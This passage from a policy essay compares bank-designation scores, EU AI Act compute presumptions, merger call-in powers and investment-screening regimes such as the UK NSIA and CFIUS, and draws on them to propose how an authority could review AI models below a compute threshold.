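There is some evidence for blaming the higher threshold. The Federal Reserve's own review estimated that, under the earlier liquidity rules, the company would have been about 9 per cent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17 per cent short in February 2023. The company would have had to hold more cash or safe assets, and supervisors would have had an earlier warning.

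The 2018 law still allowed the Federal Reserve to keep stricter rules for banks of this size, but it chose lighter ones in 2019 and phased them in slowly. The company roughly tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, yet would not have had its first supervisory stress test until 2024. Those tests concentrated on recessions with falling interest rates, so they might not have revealed the problem anyway. Supervisors had already found serious weaknesses at the bank but had not forced it to fix them quickly.

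The bank's failure is evidence that discretion below a threshold protects people only if the authority is willing to use it, and quickly enough to keep up with a fast-growing firm. It does not prove that a $50 billion threshold would have saved the bank.

### Scoring the largest banks

Regulators identify the world's most important banks by a score, which uses more information than a single threshold and relies less on opinion than a vote. The Basel Committee, an international group of banking regulators, developed the method, which groups indicators into five equally weighted categories. It used twelve indicators when the Federal Reserve (2018) described it, and a later revision added one.

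For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks. They express the result in basis points, or hundredths of a per cent. The table shows a simplified calculation for an invented bank, with one indicator in each category:

| Category | Share of the sample's total | Basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.0% | 200 |
| Links with other financial firms | 1.6% | 160 |
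| Services that would be hard to replace | 0.8% | 80 |
| Complexity | 1.0% | 100 |
| Business across borders | 1.4% | 140 |
| **Average** | | **136** |

The cutoff is 130, so this bank is on the list and must hold extra capital worth 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Banks with higher scores must hold more. Supervisors can add a bank below the cutoff, but the Basel Committee expects them to override the score only in exceptional cases and to document their reasons.

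Because the score measures shares, it can change even if the bank does not. If every other bank in the sample grew by 10 per cent and this one stayed the same size, its score would fall to about 124 and it would drop off the list. American regulators therefore also calculate a second score, which uses fixed multipliers, so it does not fall merely because other banks grow. The Federal Reserve explains that this score measures reliance on short-term wholesale funding in place of the category for hard-to-replace services. Banks can also lower some figures by shrinking briefly before a reporting date.

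An AI authority could score developers in the same way, using their shares of research computing, numbers of users and models' test results. This would avoid some of the errors that come from relying on a single criterion, such as missing an excellent model because its developer has no revenue. But averaging suits banks better than dangerous capabilities. A developer that scored 500 on capability and zero in four other categories would average 100 and stay off the list, even if its model could help someone make a biological weapon. A law could avoid this by also listing any developer that exceeds a set level on one critical indicator.

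### Presumption and rebuttal under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classifies such a model as having systemic risk and places heavier duties on its provider. The Commission can start from this compute threshold, whereas the Federal Reserve had to wait for a committee to make a case for designating MetLife.

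With its two-week notification, the developer may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the regime. The Act sets no deadline for that decision.

A developer that wants to rebut the presumption may have to do so before it has a model to test. If it commits on 1 March to a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, when it can offer plans and comparisons but no test results. A better rule would let developers submit a rebuttal after training, with the heavier duties applying in the meantime.

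A developer's best argument for a rebuttal is that its model lags well behind the frontier. More developers will be able to make this argument as the largest training runs grow, and the Commission could receive dozens of such arguments by the end of 2028, based on Kumar and Manning's forecast. The Commission should ask for test results in each case, because Anthropic's efficient models show that modest compute does not prove modest capability.

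The Digital Markets Act, an EU law of 2022 on large online platforms, has a similar presumption and almost the same wording for rebuttals. The Commission has accepted quite a few, including those for Gmail, Apple's iMessage, Microsoft's Bing and the social network X. Rebuttals can therefore succeed even though the law allows them only "exceptionally", at least for services that had many users but a weak position in their market. The Commission rejected ByteDance's rebuttal for TikTok, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in 2024. The Commission also designated Apple's iPadOS, even though it had too few users to meet the thresholds.

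The AI Act has no comparable record yet. By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public case of a developer rebutting the presumption or of the Commission designating a model below the threshold. This is little evidence either way, because the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026, and a developer may prefer not to publicise an argument that its model is not among the most capable.

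### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model, whether or not the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, has alerted it. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
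- the training compute, or related measures such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- the results of tests of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users have access
- the number of registered end-users

The list gives no weights and, apart from the figure for business users, no cutoffs, so a developer can't calculate its result as a bank can. The list is broad so that the Commission can designate a cheap model that performs unusually well, or one of moderate ability that thousands of companies depend on. But a developer with 10,000 business customers and an ordinary model would have reason to ask for guidance on how much a model's reach counts when its capabilities are ordinary.

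This power will matter more as training becomes more efficient. Once a capability takes less than 10^25 FLOP to train, the presumption will no longer cover new models that have it. The Commission will then have to designate those models one at a time, and it will bear the burden of proof.

The Commission would also have to find models below the threshold before it could designate them. American regulators could use published accounts to screen non-banks, but developers below the threshold have no duty to notify the Commission of their models, and many keep their compute secret. The panel's experts may notice a surprising result on a public test, but they are less likely to notice a model offered only to selected customers. Requiring developers to submit a short form for models somewhat below the threshold would give the Commission an initial list.

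A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment after six months, if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer can ask again after another six months. The American council has to reassess its designations every year whether or not the firm asks, which better protects a small developer that can't afford to keep applying.

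If new models came out every 60 days, the gap between OpenAI's two recent releases, a designated model would be superseded about three times in the six months before its developer could ask for a reassessment. At that rate, the 520 days between the council's first notice to MetLife and its final vote would cover more than eight releases. Because a designation under the AI Act applies to a model, a successor that also stayed below the threshold could require a new decision.

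An authority could avoid designating each new model separately by designating the developer, or a family of models that share an architecture and training method, and reviewing that decision each year. The developer would then know before training its next model that the model was covered. The developer should also be able to get a covered model exempted by showing that it is harmless, because a developer that makes one dangerous model may also make many small ones that need no review.

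## Writing a call-in power: the experience of merger control

The European Commission has apparently never used its power to designate an AI model below the compute threshold, so a drafter can't yet learn much from it. Competition authorities have more experience with call-in powers. Several European countries let them call in a merger that is too small for compulsory notification, and companies have gone to court over the limits of those powers.

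### How Italy's power works

Italy gave its competition authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), a call-in power in August 2022. Under AGCM's *Notice on the Enforcement of Article 16(1-bis) of Law 287* (2024), the authority can order companies to notify a merger if three conditions hold:

1. The merger meets one of Italy's two ordinary turnover thresholds, or the companies together have more than €5 billion in turnover worldwide.
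2. The information AGCM holds points to "concrete risks" to competition in Italy or a substantial part of it. AGCM must also consider any harm to small, innovative companies.
3. No more than six months have passed since the merger took effect.

Companies must notify AGCM of a merger only if it meets both ordinary thresholds. These are currently €595 million for the companies' combined Italian turnover and €36 million for the individual Italian turnover of at least two of them (AGCM, *Comunicazione relativa all'applicazione dell'articolo 16, comma 1-bis, della legge 10 ottobre 1990*, 2024). If a company with €2 billion of Italian sales buys a start-up with none, the deal meets only the first threshold. The companies don't have to notify it, but AGCM can call it in.

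A buyer as large as Nvidia has more than €5 billion in turnover on its own, so all its purchases meet the turnover condition. For purchases by the largest technology companies, the only practical limits on the call-in power are therefore the required risk to competition and the six-month deadline.

AGCM has published figures that indicate when it is unlikely to use the power. For a merger of competitors, a call-in is unlikely if their combined market share is under 25 per cent. If the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares) is above 2,000 after the merger, a call-in is also unlikely if the merger raised the index by less than 150. For example, a company with 30 per cent of a market that buys one with 2 per cent raises the index by 120 (32² − 30² − 2²).

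However, AGCM may look beyond these figures if the target is a promising start-up, does important research or is bought for a very high price relative to its turnover. These deals escape ordinary turnover thresholds, so companies buying start-ups can rely on the figures less than companies in conventional mergers can. AGCM can act even when no party has sales in Italy, for instance if Italians use the target's free service or its research could lead to products for the Italian market.

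To call in a merger, AGCM sends each company an order that gives reasons. The companies must then notify the merger within 30 days or face fines, though AGCM can extend the deadline. Once the notification is complete, AGCM has 30 days to decide whether to open an investigation, and the ordinary merger rules apply from then on. AGCM can also ask the European Commission to take the case.

Companies can contact AGCM voluntarily up to two months after closing. In August 2026, AGCM cut its deadline for replying from 60 days to 30. A company that writes before closing can therefore find out within about a month whether AGCM will demand a notification, while one that doesn't write could face that demand until six months after closing.

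### Wider and narrower powers elsewhere

Other countries have set different limits, which the law firm White & Case compares in White & Case's *Think you are below the radar*:

| Country | Turnover condition | What the authority must find |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | One of two national thresholds, or €5 billion worldwide | Concrete risks to competition |
| Sweden | More than 1 billion kronor in Sweden for the parties together | Special reasons, such as signs of significant harm to competition |
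| Denmark | At least 50 million kroner (about €6.7 million) in Denmark for the parties together | A risk that the merger will significantly impede competition |
| Ireland | None | That the merger may affect competition in Ireland |

Denmark's turnover condition excludes only mergers between very small companies, and Ireland has no such condition. But Ireland's time limit is shorter than Italy's. The Irish authority has 60 working days, or about 12 weeks, to call in a merger, counted from the earliest of three dates: the announcement of a public bid, the day the authority learns that the parties have signed, and the day the deal closes. Companies can make this period start earlier by telling the authority as soon as they sign. The authority loses the power to call in an unnoticed deal about 12 weeks after it closes, compared with six months in Italy. If the authority calls in a merger that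 has already closed, it can impose interim measures during the review.

Ireland's power also made it easier to relax the ordinary thresholds. *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (Boyce, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Gray, a member of the Irish competition authority, called call-in powers "pro-business" for this reason. Gray expected higher thresholds from July 2026 to remove about half of the roughly 100 notifications Ireland receives each year. If an Irish filing costs €18,700, the German government's estimate for a German one, that would save companies around €935,000 a year. A single harmful merger that the authority missed could outweigh this modest saving.

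### Why the Commission lost the Illumina case

The European Commission first tried to review small mergers without a call-in power. Under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, a member state can ask it to examine a merger below the EU thresholds if the merger affects trade between member states and threatens to significantly affect competition in that state. In 2021, the Commission adopted guidance under which states could refer even mergers below their own national thresholds (Crowell & Moring, *One Year After Illumina/Grail*, 2025).

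The test case had begun in September 2020, when Illumina, an American genetics company, announced that it would buy Grail, which develops blood tests for detecting cancer early. Grail had no turnover worldwide, so the companies did not have to notify any European authority. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), a press release, describes what followed. The Commission received a complaint about the deal and invited member states to refer it. France did so, and five other countries joined the request. The Commission accepted the case in April 2021 and prohibited the deal in 2022. It also fined Illumina €432 million for closing the purchase before the review had ended.

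Illumina lost in the EU's General Court in 2022 but won on appeal in the Court of Justice on 3 September 2024. The Court of Justice held that a national authority cannot refer a merger that falls below the thresholds in its own law, and that Article 22 was not a "corrective mechanism" for every harmful merger that the thresholds missed. It also stressed that companies must be able to work out easily whether a deal needs review, which authority will review it and what procedure applies. Mondaq's *The EU Court of Justice's judgment in Illumina/Grail* reports that the court considered it the EU legislature's job to change the regulation's scope if the thresholds let too much through.

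On the Commission's reading, it would review the largest mergers, national authorities would review the middle ones, and the Commission would again be responsible for the smallest. Stibbe's *Killing three birds with one stone* quotes the court's adviser, Advocate General Emiliou, who had called this arrangement "a competence sandwich".

The ruling removed the basis for the fine, but Illumina had already undone the purchase in June 2024. The ruling also ended the Commission's investigation into Microsoft's hiring of almost the entire staff of Inflection, an AI developer. The Commission had concluded that the hiring amounted to a merger, but the deal fell below the national thresholds of the states that had referred it, so those states withdrew their requests.

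### Nvidia's challenge to referrals after a call-in

A state with a call-in power can review a merger below its ordinary thresholds, so the Commission began encouraging such states to call in deals and refer them. By spring 2026, according to the law firm Weil, nine EU members had these powers. Sweden's and Lithuania's are more than 20 years old, and Italy's came two years before Illumina's victory, but that judgment made the powers more valuable to the Commission. Gray said in June 2026 that another 12 countries were due to get them.

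The first such referral concerned Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software manages computing work on AI chips. Nvidia had reportedly agreed to buy it for $700 million, although the start-up had negligible revenue. AGCM called in the deal and referred it to the Commission, which accepted the case on 31 October 2024. According to OODA Loop's *Nvidia Run:ai deal to be reviewed under EU's merger rules*, the Commission reasoned that the markets covered at least the European Economic Area and so included Italy.

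The Commission cleared the purchase without conditions on 20 December, five weeks after Nvidia notified it of the deal. DatacenterDynamics' *European Commission approves Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai* gives the Commission's main reasons. Nvidia dominated the market for graphics processors in data centres, but it had neither the technical ability nor the incentive to make its chips work badly with rival software. Customers also had enough alternatives to Run:ai.

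Nvidia still challenged the referral in January 2025. According to *Case T-15/25* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), it argued that Article 22 does not allow referrals based on "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers" and that Italy made its request too late. Article 22 gives a state 15 working days to request a referral after the parties notify a merger or make it known to that state.

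At the General Court hearing in March 2026, Nvidia accused the Commission of trying again to expand its powers without legislation. It said this affected all its deals, present and future (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an 'unlawful attempt' to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*). The Commission maintained that it could accept such referrals because, on its reading of the Illumina judgment, the referring state only needs the power to review the merger under its own law, which a call-in power provides. The judges asked why Nvidia had not contested the call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*). If the call-in was valid under Italian law, Italy had the jurisdiction that France had lacked over Grail.

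There appeared to be no judgment by early December 2026. Each side can rely on a different part of the Illumina ruling. The Commission's position fits what the court decided, since Italy had power over the merger, while Nvidia can point to the court's reasons, since a company can't easily tell in advance whether AGCM will see a concrete risk. Toffoletti's *Da Illumina-Grail a NVIDIA/Run:AI* uses those reasons to argue that Italy's rules should put legal certainty ahead of catching every harmful merger.

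Nvidia's second ground looks weaker, because in July 2025 the General Court rejected a similar argument about a merger of drinks companies in Luxembourg. The court found that the information the authority first had was not enough for it to judge whether a referral was possible. The companies have appealed.

If Nvidia won, states would keep their national call-in powers but could no longer refer called-in deals to the Commission. Gray warned that several national authorities might then review the same deal at different times.

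The outcome could matter for Nvidia's $13 billion purchase of Hugging Face, which the companies announced in September 2026. About half of Hugging Face's employees work in Paris, according to Euronews' *Could Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty* (2026). In spring 2026, France was still considering whether to adopt a call-in power. Without one, the French authority could not call in the deal if it fell below France's thresholds. The Italian authority could call in a deal below Italy's thresholds if it found a concrete risk in Italy.

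### Attacking a completed deal as an abuse

A deal that escapes both notification and call-in may still be open to challenge. In October 2016, TDF, a former state monopoly that runs France's main television transmission network, took over a competitor called Itas. The purchase fell below every threshold. A rival, Towercast, complained that TDF had abused its dominant position by buying Itas. The French competition authority rejected the complaint, reasoning that merger control had replaced this use of the abuse rules. On 16 March 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, ruling that a national authority can examine such a merger afterwards under the ban on abuse of dominance (*The prohibition of abuse of a dominant position*, 2023).

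This is the least predictable way to review a merger. It has no turnover condition, companies cannot file for clearance, and the ruling sets no deadline for review after closing. The court also declined to limit the ruling to future cases, so it applies to deals completed years earlier. In November 2025, the French authority fined Doctolib, a medical booking service, over its 2018 purchase of a competitor. Under a power like Italy's, the authority could not have called in the deal more than six months after closing.

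The ruling is less threatening than it sounds, because abuse is hard to prove. The buyer must already be dominant, and the purchase must strengthen its position so much that it "substantially fetters competition", in the words of a 1973 judgment quoted in Stek's *Breaking down killer acquisitions*. The Doctolib fine was the first of its kind, and only €50,000 of it was for the purchase, because the law was unclear when Doctolib made the deal.

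However, some authorities have extended the same reasoning to the rules on anticompetitive agreements, which do not require dominance. Belgium's authority used them in 2025 against Dossche Mills, a flour producer with 25 to 35 per cent of its market, and the company then abandoned its planned purchase of a competitor's business. France's authority used them to examine asset swaps that meat-cutting companies had made in 2015, but dropped the case in 2024 for lack of evidence.

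A country with a call-in power may still use these older rules. Sweden's authority investigated a merger of media-monitoring companies as a possible infringement because their turnover was too low for a call-in. It closed the case without taking action, but companies could not rely on the call-in power's turnover condition to protect them from investigation. A drafter who sets a minimum size or a deadline for a call-in power should therefore also decide whether the authority can pursue the same case under a more general law.

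### How often authorities call in deals

Italy has used its power the most. By 2025, White & Case had counted nine call-ins there:

| Outcome | Number of deals |
|---|---|
| Cleared after a first review | 5 |
| Cleared after a second review, with conditions | 2 |
| Abandoned by the companies | 1 |
| Referred to the Commission and cleared (Nvidia and Run:ai) | 1 |

Three of AGCM's nine call-ins ended with conditions or an abandoned deal. Germany's deal-value test brings in about 30 notifications a year but has led to only one in-depth review. AGCM wasted far less effort on harmless mergers, as one would expect when an authority picks its own cases. But these figures don't show how many harmful mergers it missed, and the companies that abandoned their deal may have done so for reasons unrelated to the review.

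Elsewhere, call-ins have been rare. Sweden's authority made seven between 2004 and 2025, or one every three years. Denmark's made its first two in August 2025, and Ireland's made its first in March 2026. Gray said that nearly every country except Italy had called in only one merger, which undercounts Sweden and Denmark but is broadly right.

The debate over the power was mostly about large companies buying innovative start-ups, but authorities have called in mergers in wood processing, freight shipping, construction and taxis. An authority that calls in a merger after closing can end up examining a business that the buyer already runs. In the Danish taxi case, Uber had already completed its purchase of Dantaxi's owner when the authority called it in, and the in-depth review began only in February 2026, six months later.

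The small number of call-ins may mean that authorities use the power with restraint or that they don't hear about many suspicious deals. The power also affects companies whose deals are never called in, because lawyers now advise clients to consider the risk of a call-in when negotiating a purchase.

### What an AI law can borrow

An AI law should state explicitly, as the EU AI Act does, that the authority may review models below the threshold. Otherwise a developer could argue, as Illumina did, that the authority is using a general provision to bypass a limit set by lawmakers. A court victory could come too late to help the developer. Illumina won three months after giving up Grail, and an AI model could be obsolete long before a court ruled on its review. The law should also settle which authority takes the case if several could call in the same model, as could happen under separate state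 laws in the United States.

The authority also has to learn that a case exists. Companies usually announce large mergers, and competitors have good reason to complain about them. The Grail case began with a complaint. Vanderlande's purchase of Siemens Logistics, an airport baggage business, reached the Commission after long lobbying by a rival, Beumer. Portugal asked the Commission to take the case in April 2026, but the Commission refused because more than a year had passed since the deal closed.

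While an AI laboratory is using a new model only internally, outsiders may not know it exists. Rivals who don't know about the model can't complain about it, and it has no customers who could. The people most likely to know are the laboratory's employees, outside testers and the companies that rent computing capacity to it. A law creating an AI call-in power therefore needs to protect employees who report concerns and let the authority demand information before opening a review, as Italy's competition authority (AGCM) can. If the law limits the time for calling in a model, the period should start only when the authority knows enough to judge the case. If it started at first internal use, a developer could escape review by keeping the model secret until the deadline passed.

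### Where a model differs from a merger

A time limit on call-ins is harder to set for AI models than for mergers, because a model keeps changing after its release, whereas a merger closes on a particular date. If a law copied Italy's rule and allowed a call-in only within six months of release, the power could expire before the model acquired the ability that made it dangerous. But if every change restarted the six months, a developer that updated its model each month would always face the risk of a call-in.

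One compromise would be to restart the period only after changes listed in the law, such as giving the model control of computer systems, opening it to the public or publishing its weights. Developers could then tell when a model might be called in, and minor updates would not restart the period. The list would need regular revision because it might not include new ways of improving a model.

Germany has a different power that may suit AI better. After an inquiry into a sector, its competition authority can order a company to notify all its future mergers there, whatever their size. The authority issued its first such order in November 2025, to the waste company Remondis. An AI authority that found serious problems in one model could similarly order the developer to notify every successor for, say, two years. The authority would not have to discover each model itself, and the developer would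 know in advance which models it had to notify.

Danger is also harder to judge for AI than for mergers. A competition authority can start from market shares and decades of earlier cases, so AGCM can tell companies that it is unlikely to call in a merger between competitors whose combined market share is below 25 per cent. No comparable figure exists for the danger of an AI model. If lawmakers simply copied the Italian phrase "concrete risks", developers would have far less idea than merging companies of what it meant.

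## Joining compulsory notification to a call-in power: investment screening

National security risk can't be measured by market share either, but governments regularly have to judge which company purchases create it. Investment screening means reviewing purchases that could give an unsuitable owner control of sensitive technology or infrastructure. Under Britain's *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, in force since January 2022, buyers must notify the government of purchases in listed sectors, and a minister can call in almost any other purchase for review.

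### What the British law covers

The law firm Stevens & Bolton lists the 17 sectors with compulsory notification, which include artificial intelligence, computing hardware, data infrastructure, defence and synthetic biology. The call-in power reaches much further:

| | Compulsory notification | Call-in power |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Those active in a listed sector in the UK | Any with activities or customers in the UK |
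| Assets | None | Land, equipment, source code, algorithms, trade secrets and others |
| Control the buyer gains | Shares or votes rising above 25 or 50 per cent or reaching 75 per cent, or enough votes to pass or block resolutions | The same, or "material" influence over the company's policy |
| What starts a review | The government's decision after a notification | A minister's reasonable suspicion of a risk to national security |

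Neither compulsory notification nor the call-in power has a minimum price or turnover, so a buyer that takes 30 per cent of an AI start-up with no sales must notify the government. The rules apply to British buyers as well as foreign ones. Once the government accepts a notification, it has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. The buyer may not complete a notifiable purchase without approval.

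Parties to a deal outside the compulsory list can notify voluntarily and get an answer in the same period. After the government replies that it will take no further action, it can reopen the case only if somebody gave it false or misleading information that affected the decision.

### The published statement

The minister must publish a statement of how the government expects to use the power before calling in any deal. The government must consult on a draft and lay the statement before Parliament, where either House can reject it within 40 days. The government must review the statement at least every five years.

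The current version, the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2024), sets out three risk factors: what the target does, who the buyer is and how much control the buyer gains. Two of its seven worked examples are about AI. In one, a British investor buys 49 per cent of an AI start-up and must notify. The minister might call the deal in even though the buyer looks harmless, because the technology could have military uses. In the other, a university licenses AI research on robotics to a logistics company. Nobody has to notify that deal, but the minister might call it in because the company's minority shareholders are from a country whose laws give its government access to private data.

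These examples show companies which facts matter, but they do not guarantee a particular decision. The minister must take the statement into account, but under the Act nothing in the statement limits the call-in power. A company that relied on the statement would probably have a weaker case than MetLife had when it held the American stability council to its guidance. The Act also leaves "national security" undefined, which the Cabinet Office defends as necessary for flexibility.

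### Looking back at completed deals

The minister can call in a completed deal within six months of becoming aware of it, but no later than five years after it took place. If a deal closed in March 2024 and the minister first became aware of it in February 2029, the minister would have about a month to call it in.

If a buyer skips a compulsory notification, the five-year limit does not apply. The only limit is the six-month period, which starts when the government finds out about the purchase. The purchase is also void, so in law the buyer never acquired the shares. Completing it without approval is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison for individuals and, for businesses, fines of up to £10 million or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

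The government can correct an innocent mistake by validating the purchase afterwards, and anyone materially affected by the purchase being void can apply for this. It has enforced the rules leniently. A&O Shearman's *Business as usual?* reports that officials identified 42 possible missed filings in the year to March 2026 and 60 the year before, but imposed no penalties. The risk that a purchase will be void may do more than the fines to make buyers comply, because banks and later purchasers will want proof that the buyer owns the company.

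Under Cabinet Office policy, the minister judges the risk from a completed deal as it stands on the date of the decision. A start-up that looked harmless when it was bought may have developed a sensitive product three years later, and the buyer could then face a review. This policy suits fast-moving technology, but buyers that did not notify face a risk they can't measure when they buy.

### What the government receives and what it uses

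Charles Russell Speechlys' *The National Security and Investment Act, Five Years On* sets out the official figures:

| Year to March | Notifications received | Notified deals reviewed | Call-ins | Final orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 865 | 757 | 65 | 15 |
| 2024 | 906 | 847 | 41 | 5 |
| 2025 | 1,143 | 1,079 | 56 | 17 |
| 2026 | 1,324 | 1,220 | 60 | 9 |

A final order blocks a deal, unwinds it or attaches conditions. In the latest year the government called in 54 of the 1,220 notified deals it reviewed:

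54 / 1,220 ≈ 4.4%

The other six call-ins were deals that nobody had notified. Of the nine final orders, only one blocked a purchase outright.

Unnotified deals made up a tenth of the call-ins but, according to A&O Shearman, three of the nine final orders. If Britain had relied on notifications alone, it would have missed those three. The numbers are small, and an order can follow a call-in from the year before, but looking for unnotified deals seems more useful than the six call-ins alone would suggest.

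About 11 of the 147 voluntary notifications (7.5 per cent) led to a call-in, compared with about 42 of the 1,135 compulsory ones (3.7 per cent). Companies and their lawyers seem to be reasonably good at recognising which deals might worry the government.

Notifications rose by 53 per cent between the first and last years in the table, while call-ins fell slightly. One reason the extra notifications did not lead to more call-ins is that notification is compulsory based on what the target does, regardless of who is buying. British buyers took part in 72 per cent of the notifications the government accepted in the latest year and Chinese buyers in only 1 or 2 per cent, yet Chinese buyers were involved in 30 per cent of call-ins. The Act lets the government exempt some kinds of buyer from compulsory notification, but exempting all British buyers would be a mistake. It would remove most of the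 paperwork, but British buyers were also involved in about half the call-ins.

### The cost of filing to be safe

A company makes a precautionary filing when it is unsure whether the rules apply or whether the authority will call in its deal. Even before the Act came into force, the law firm HSF Kramer (2021) advised that notifying might be sensible if a call-in seemed likely. Unpredictable policy makes this advice more attractive. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, from the defence think tank RUSI (September 2026), finds it uncertain which capabilities the British government will decide it must control.

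The German government puts the cost of a merger notification at €18,700. At that rate, a rough estimate is that notifying the 1,166 deals Britain cleared without calling them in during the latest year cost the parties about €22 million. Voluntary notifications would account for only about €2.5 million of this. Most of the cost therefore comes from the compulsory list, although some companies file under it as a precaution because they can't tell whether a sector's definition covers them.

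Harmless filings also slow down the others. The government took a median of 11 working days to accept a compulsory notification as complete, up from seven the year before, and the 30-day review period starts only after acceptance. A&O Shearman notes that the government dropped its five-day target for accepting notifications the day after it published these figures. Norton Rose Fulbright says the volume of filings reinforces existing concerns that the regime is too broad.

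The government plans to narrow the list. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) confirmed that companies which only use "off-the-shelf" AI would no longer face compulsory screening, while those that develop or modify advanced AI still would. Some internal reorganisations would also become exempt. The call-in power makes narrowing the list much less risky, because the minister could still review the purchase of a company that had left it. This may be the best argument for combining the two triggers, since a drafter can keep the compulsory part narrow and clear while the call-in power covers other cases.

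### How the United States looks for unfiled deals

For decades, filing was voluntary at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury. A 2018 law allowed CFIUS to require short filings called declarations, and CFIUS began requiring them that November. Filing is now compulsory for some investments in critical technology and for some in which a foreign government has a substantial interest.

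Most declarations are still voluntary. In its report for 2025, CFIUS counts 140 declarations, 51 of them compulsory, and 207 full notices. Some of the notices may have been compulsory too, since a company that must file can use either form. Companies file voluntarily mainly to obtain a safe harbour, which means that CFIUS will not review a cleared deal again unless, for example, the parties misstated something material or broke an agreement with the government.

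A short-form declaration is usually enough. CFIUS cleared 92 of the 140 declarations without asking for more and requested a full notice for 36. For another 11, it said it could not reach a conclusion, which left the companies without a safe harbour unless they filed again.

CFIUS can also review a deal that nobody filed, before or after completion, and the law sets no time limit. Its staff look for such deals in commercial databases, news reports, tips from the public, referrals from other agencies and classified intelligence. In 2025 they identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing in nine. Inquiries fell that year, which Clifford Chance (2026) thinks was probably due to the long government shutdown. The search takes a lot of work to produce nine filings, but CFIUS describes the cases that start this way as among its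 most complex.

### What a late review cost in the Grindr case

In January 2016, Beijing Kunlun Tech, a Chinese games company, bought about 60 per cent of Grindr, an American dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men. It bought the rest in 2018 and did not notify CFIUS of either purchase. Grindr held its users' locations and private messages, and in some cases their HIV status, which an intelligence service could use for blackmail. Reuters reported in 2019 that Kunlun had given engineers in Beijing access to such data.

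CFIUS objected, and in May 2019 Kunlun agreed to sell the app by June 2020. Kunlun had paid about $245 million for the company and sold it for about $608 million, so it made a large profit even though the sale was forced. The delay put users at risk, because a Chinese company controlled their data for more than four years. There is no public evidence that the Chinese government obtained any of the data, but if it did, the sale could not have retrieved the copies.

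Britain's time limits might have prevented such a late review. The first purchase made the news in January 2016, and if officials had noticed, their six months would have ended that July. The second purchase would have given them another six months, because it took Kunlun past 75 per cent. America's power has no time limit, which avoids this problem but never gives certainty to a company that didn't file.

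Australia chose a longer time limit for calling in deals and a narrower safe harbour. Since 2021, foreign buyers of businesses that are sensitive for national security must notify the government whatever the price, and the Treasurer can call in other deals for up to ten years. The Treasurer also has a "last resort" power to reopen an approved deal if a material change in the business or its circumstances has created a new security risk.

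European Union lawmakers agreed in December 2025 to require every member state to screen investments in a common minimum list of sensitive fields, including AI. Each state still decides its own cases, after hearing any comments from the Commission and other states.

### The same design for AI models

An AI law could make the short form proposed earlier compulsory for models above 10^25 FLOP, and let the authority call in any other model if it reasonably suspected a serious danger to the public. The call-in power would cover models that a company uses only internally, as well as modified versions of other firms' models.

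Britain's three risk factors apply fairly well to frontier AI. The authority would consider what the model can do, who will be able to use it, and how much control those users will have over it. Users have the least control when the developer runs the model on its own servers and the most when it publishes the weights.

Models keep changing after release, so the effect of a clearance needs more thought. A clearance could cover a stated version and stated uses, and lapse if the developer went beyond them. Under Australia's approach, the clearance would stay in place, but the authority could reopen it after any material change. The first option is better for developers because they would know in advance what would end their protection.

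Voiding an unapproved release would achieve little once users have copied the weights, so an AI law would need fines and the power to suspend access. The law could still adopt the British rule that the long time limit on call-ins does not protect anyone who skipped a compulsory notification.

To find unnotified models, the authority would need a team like the American one. The team could search public test results and model-sharing platforms instead of commercial databases of deals, and cloud companies could report unusually large training orders. The team would also receive many voluntary filings from developers of small models who wanted reassurance. Britain's government can't reject a voluntary notification on the grounds that the deal is obviously harmless, but an AI authority should be able to reject filings for obviously harmless models with a standard letter, since far more people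 modify models than buy companies.

The earlier cost example illustrates what the combination might save. In that invented market, where 5 of 40 models warrant a review, a fixed threshold alone costs $70 million and a call-in power alone costs $58 million. Suppose that under the combination, developers file 20 compulsory short forms and 10 voluntary ones. Suppose also that the authority recognises all four dangerous models among the compulsory filings, and that its monitoring team has an even chance of finding the fifth.

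| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Short forms | 30 × $0.2m = $6m |
| Needless full reviews | 3 × $3m = $9m |
| Missed cases | 0.5 × $20m = $10m |
| Watching the market | $8m |
| **Total** | **$33m** |

The saving depends on how well the authority can identify dangerous models from a short form. If it identified only two of the four, the cost would rise to $73 million, more than under either trigger alone. A form without test results would make that outcome likely. The British government can reject a notification that contains too little information for it to decide whether to use its call-in power, and an AI authority would need to be able to do the same.

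## Making discretion predictable for developers

A developer whose model is below the compulsory threshold would still want to know how likely a call-in is and what would follow. Suppose an AI law lets an authority call in any model it reasonably suspects of posing "a serious danger to the public". Courts in Europe and the United States would test that power differently, but neither would demand complete certainty.

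### Foreseeability in EU law

Under the EU's principle of legal certainty, rules must be clear and precise enough for people to foresee how the law applies to them. The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar test, and accepts that people may need legal advice to foresee the consequences of what they do.

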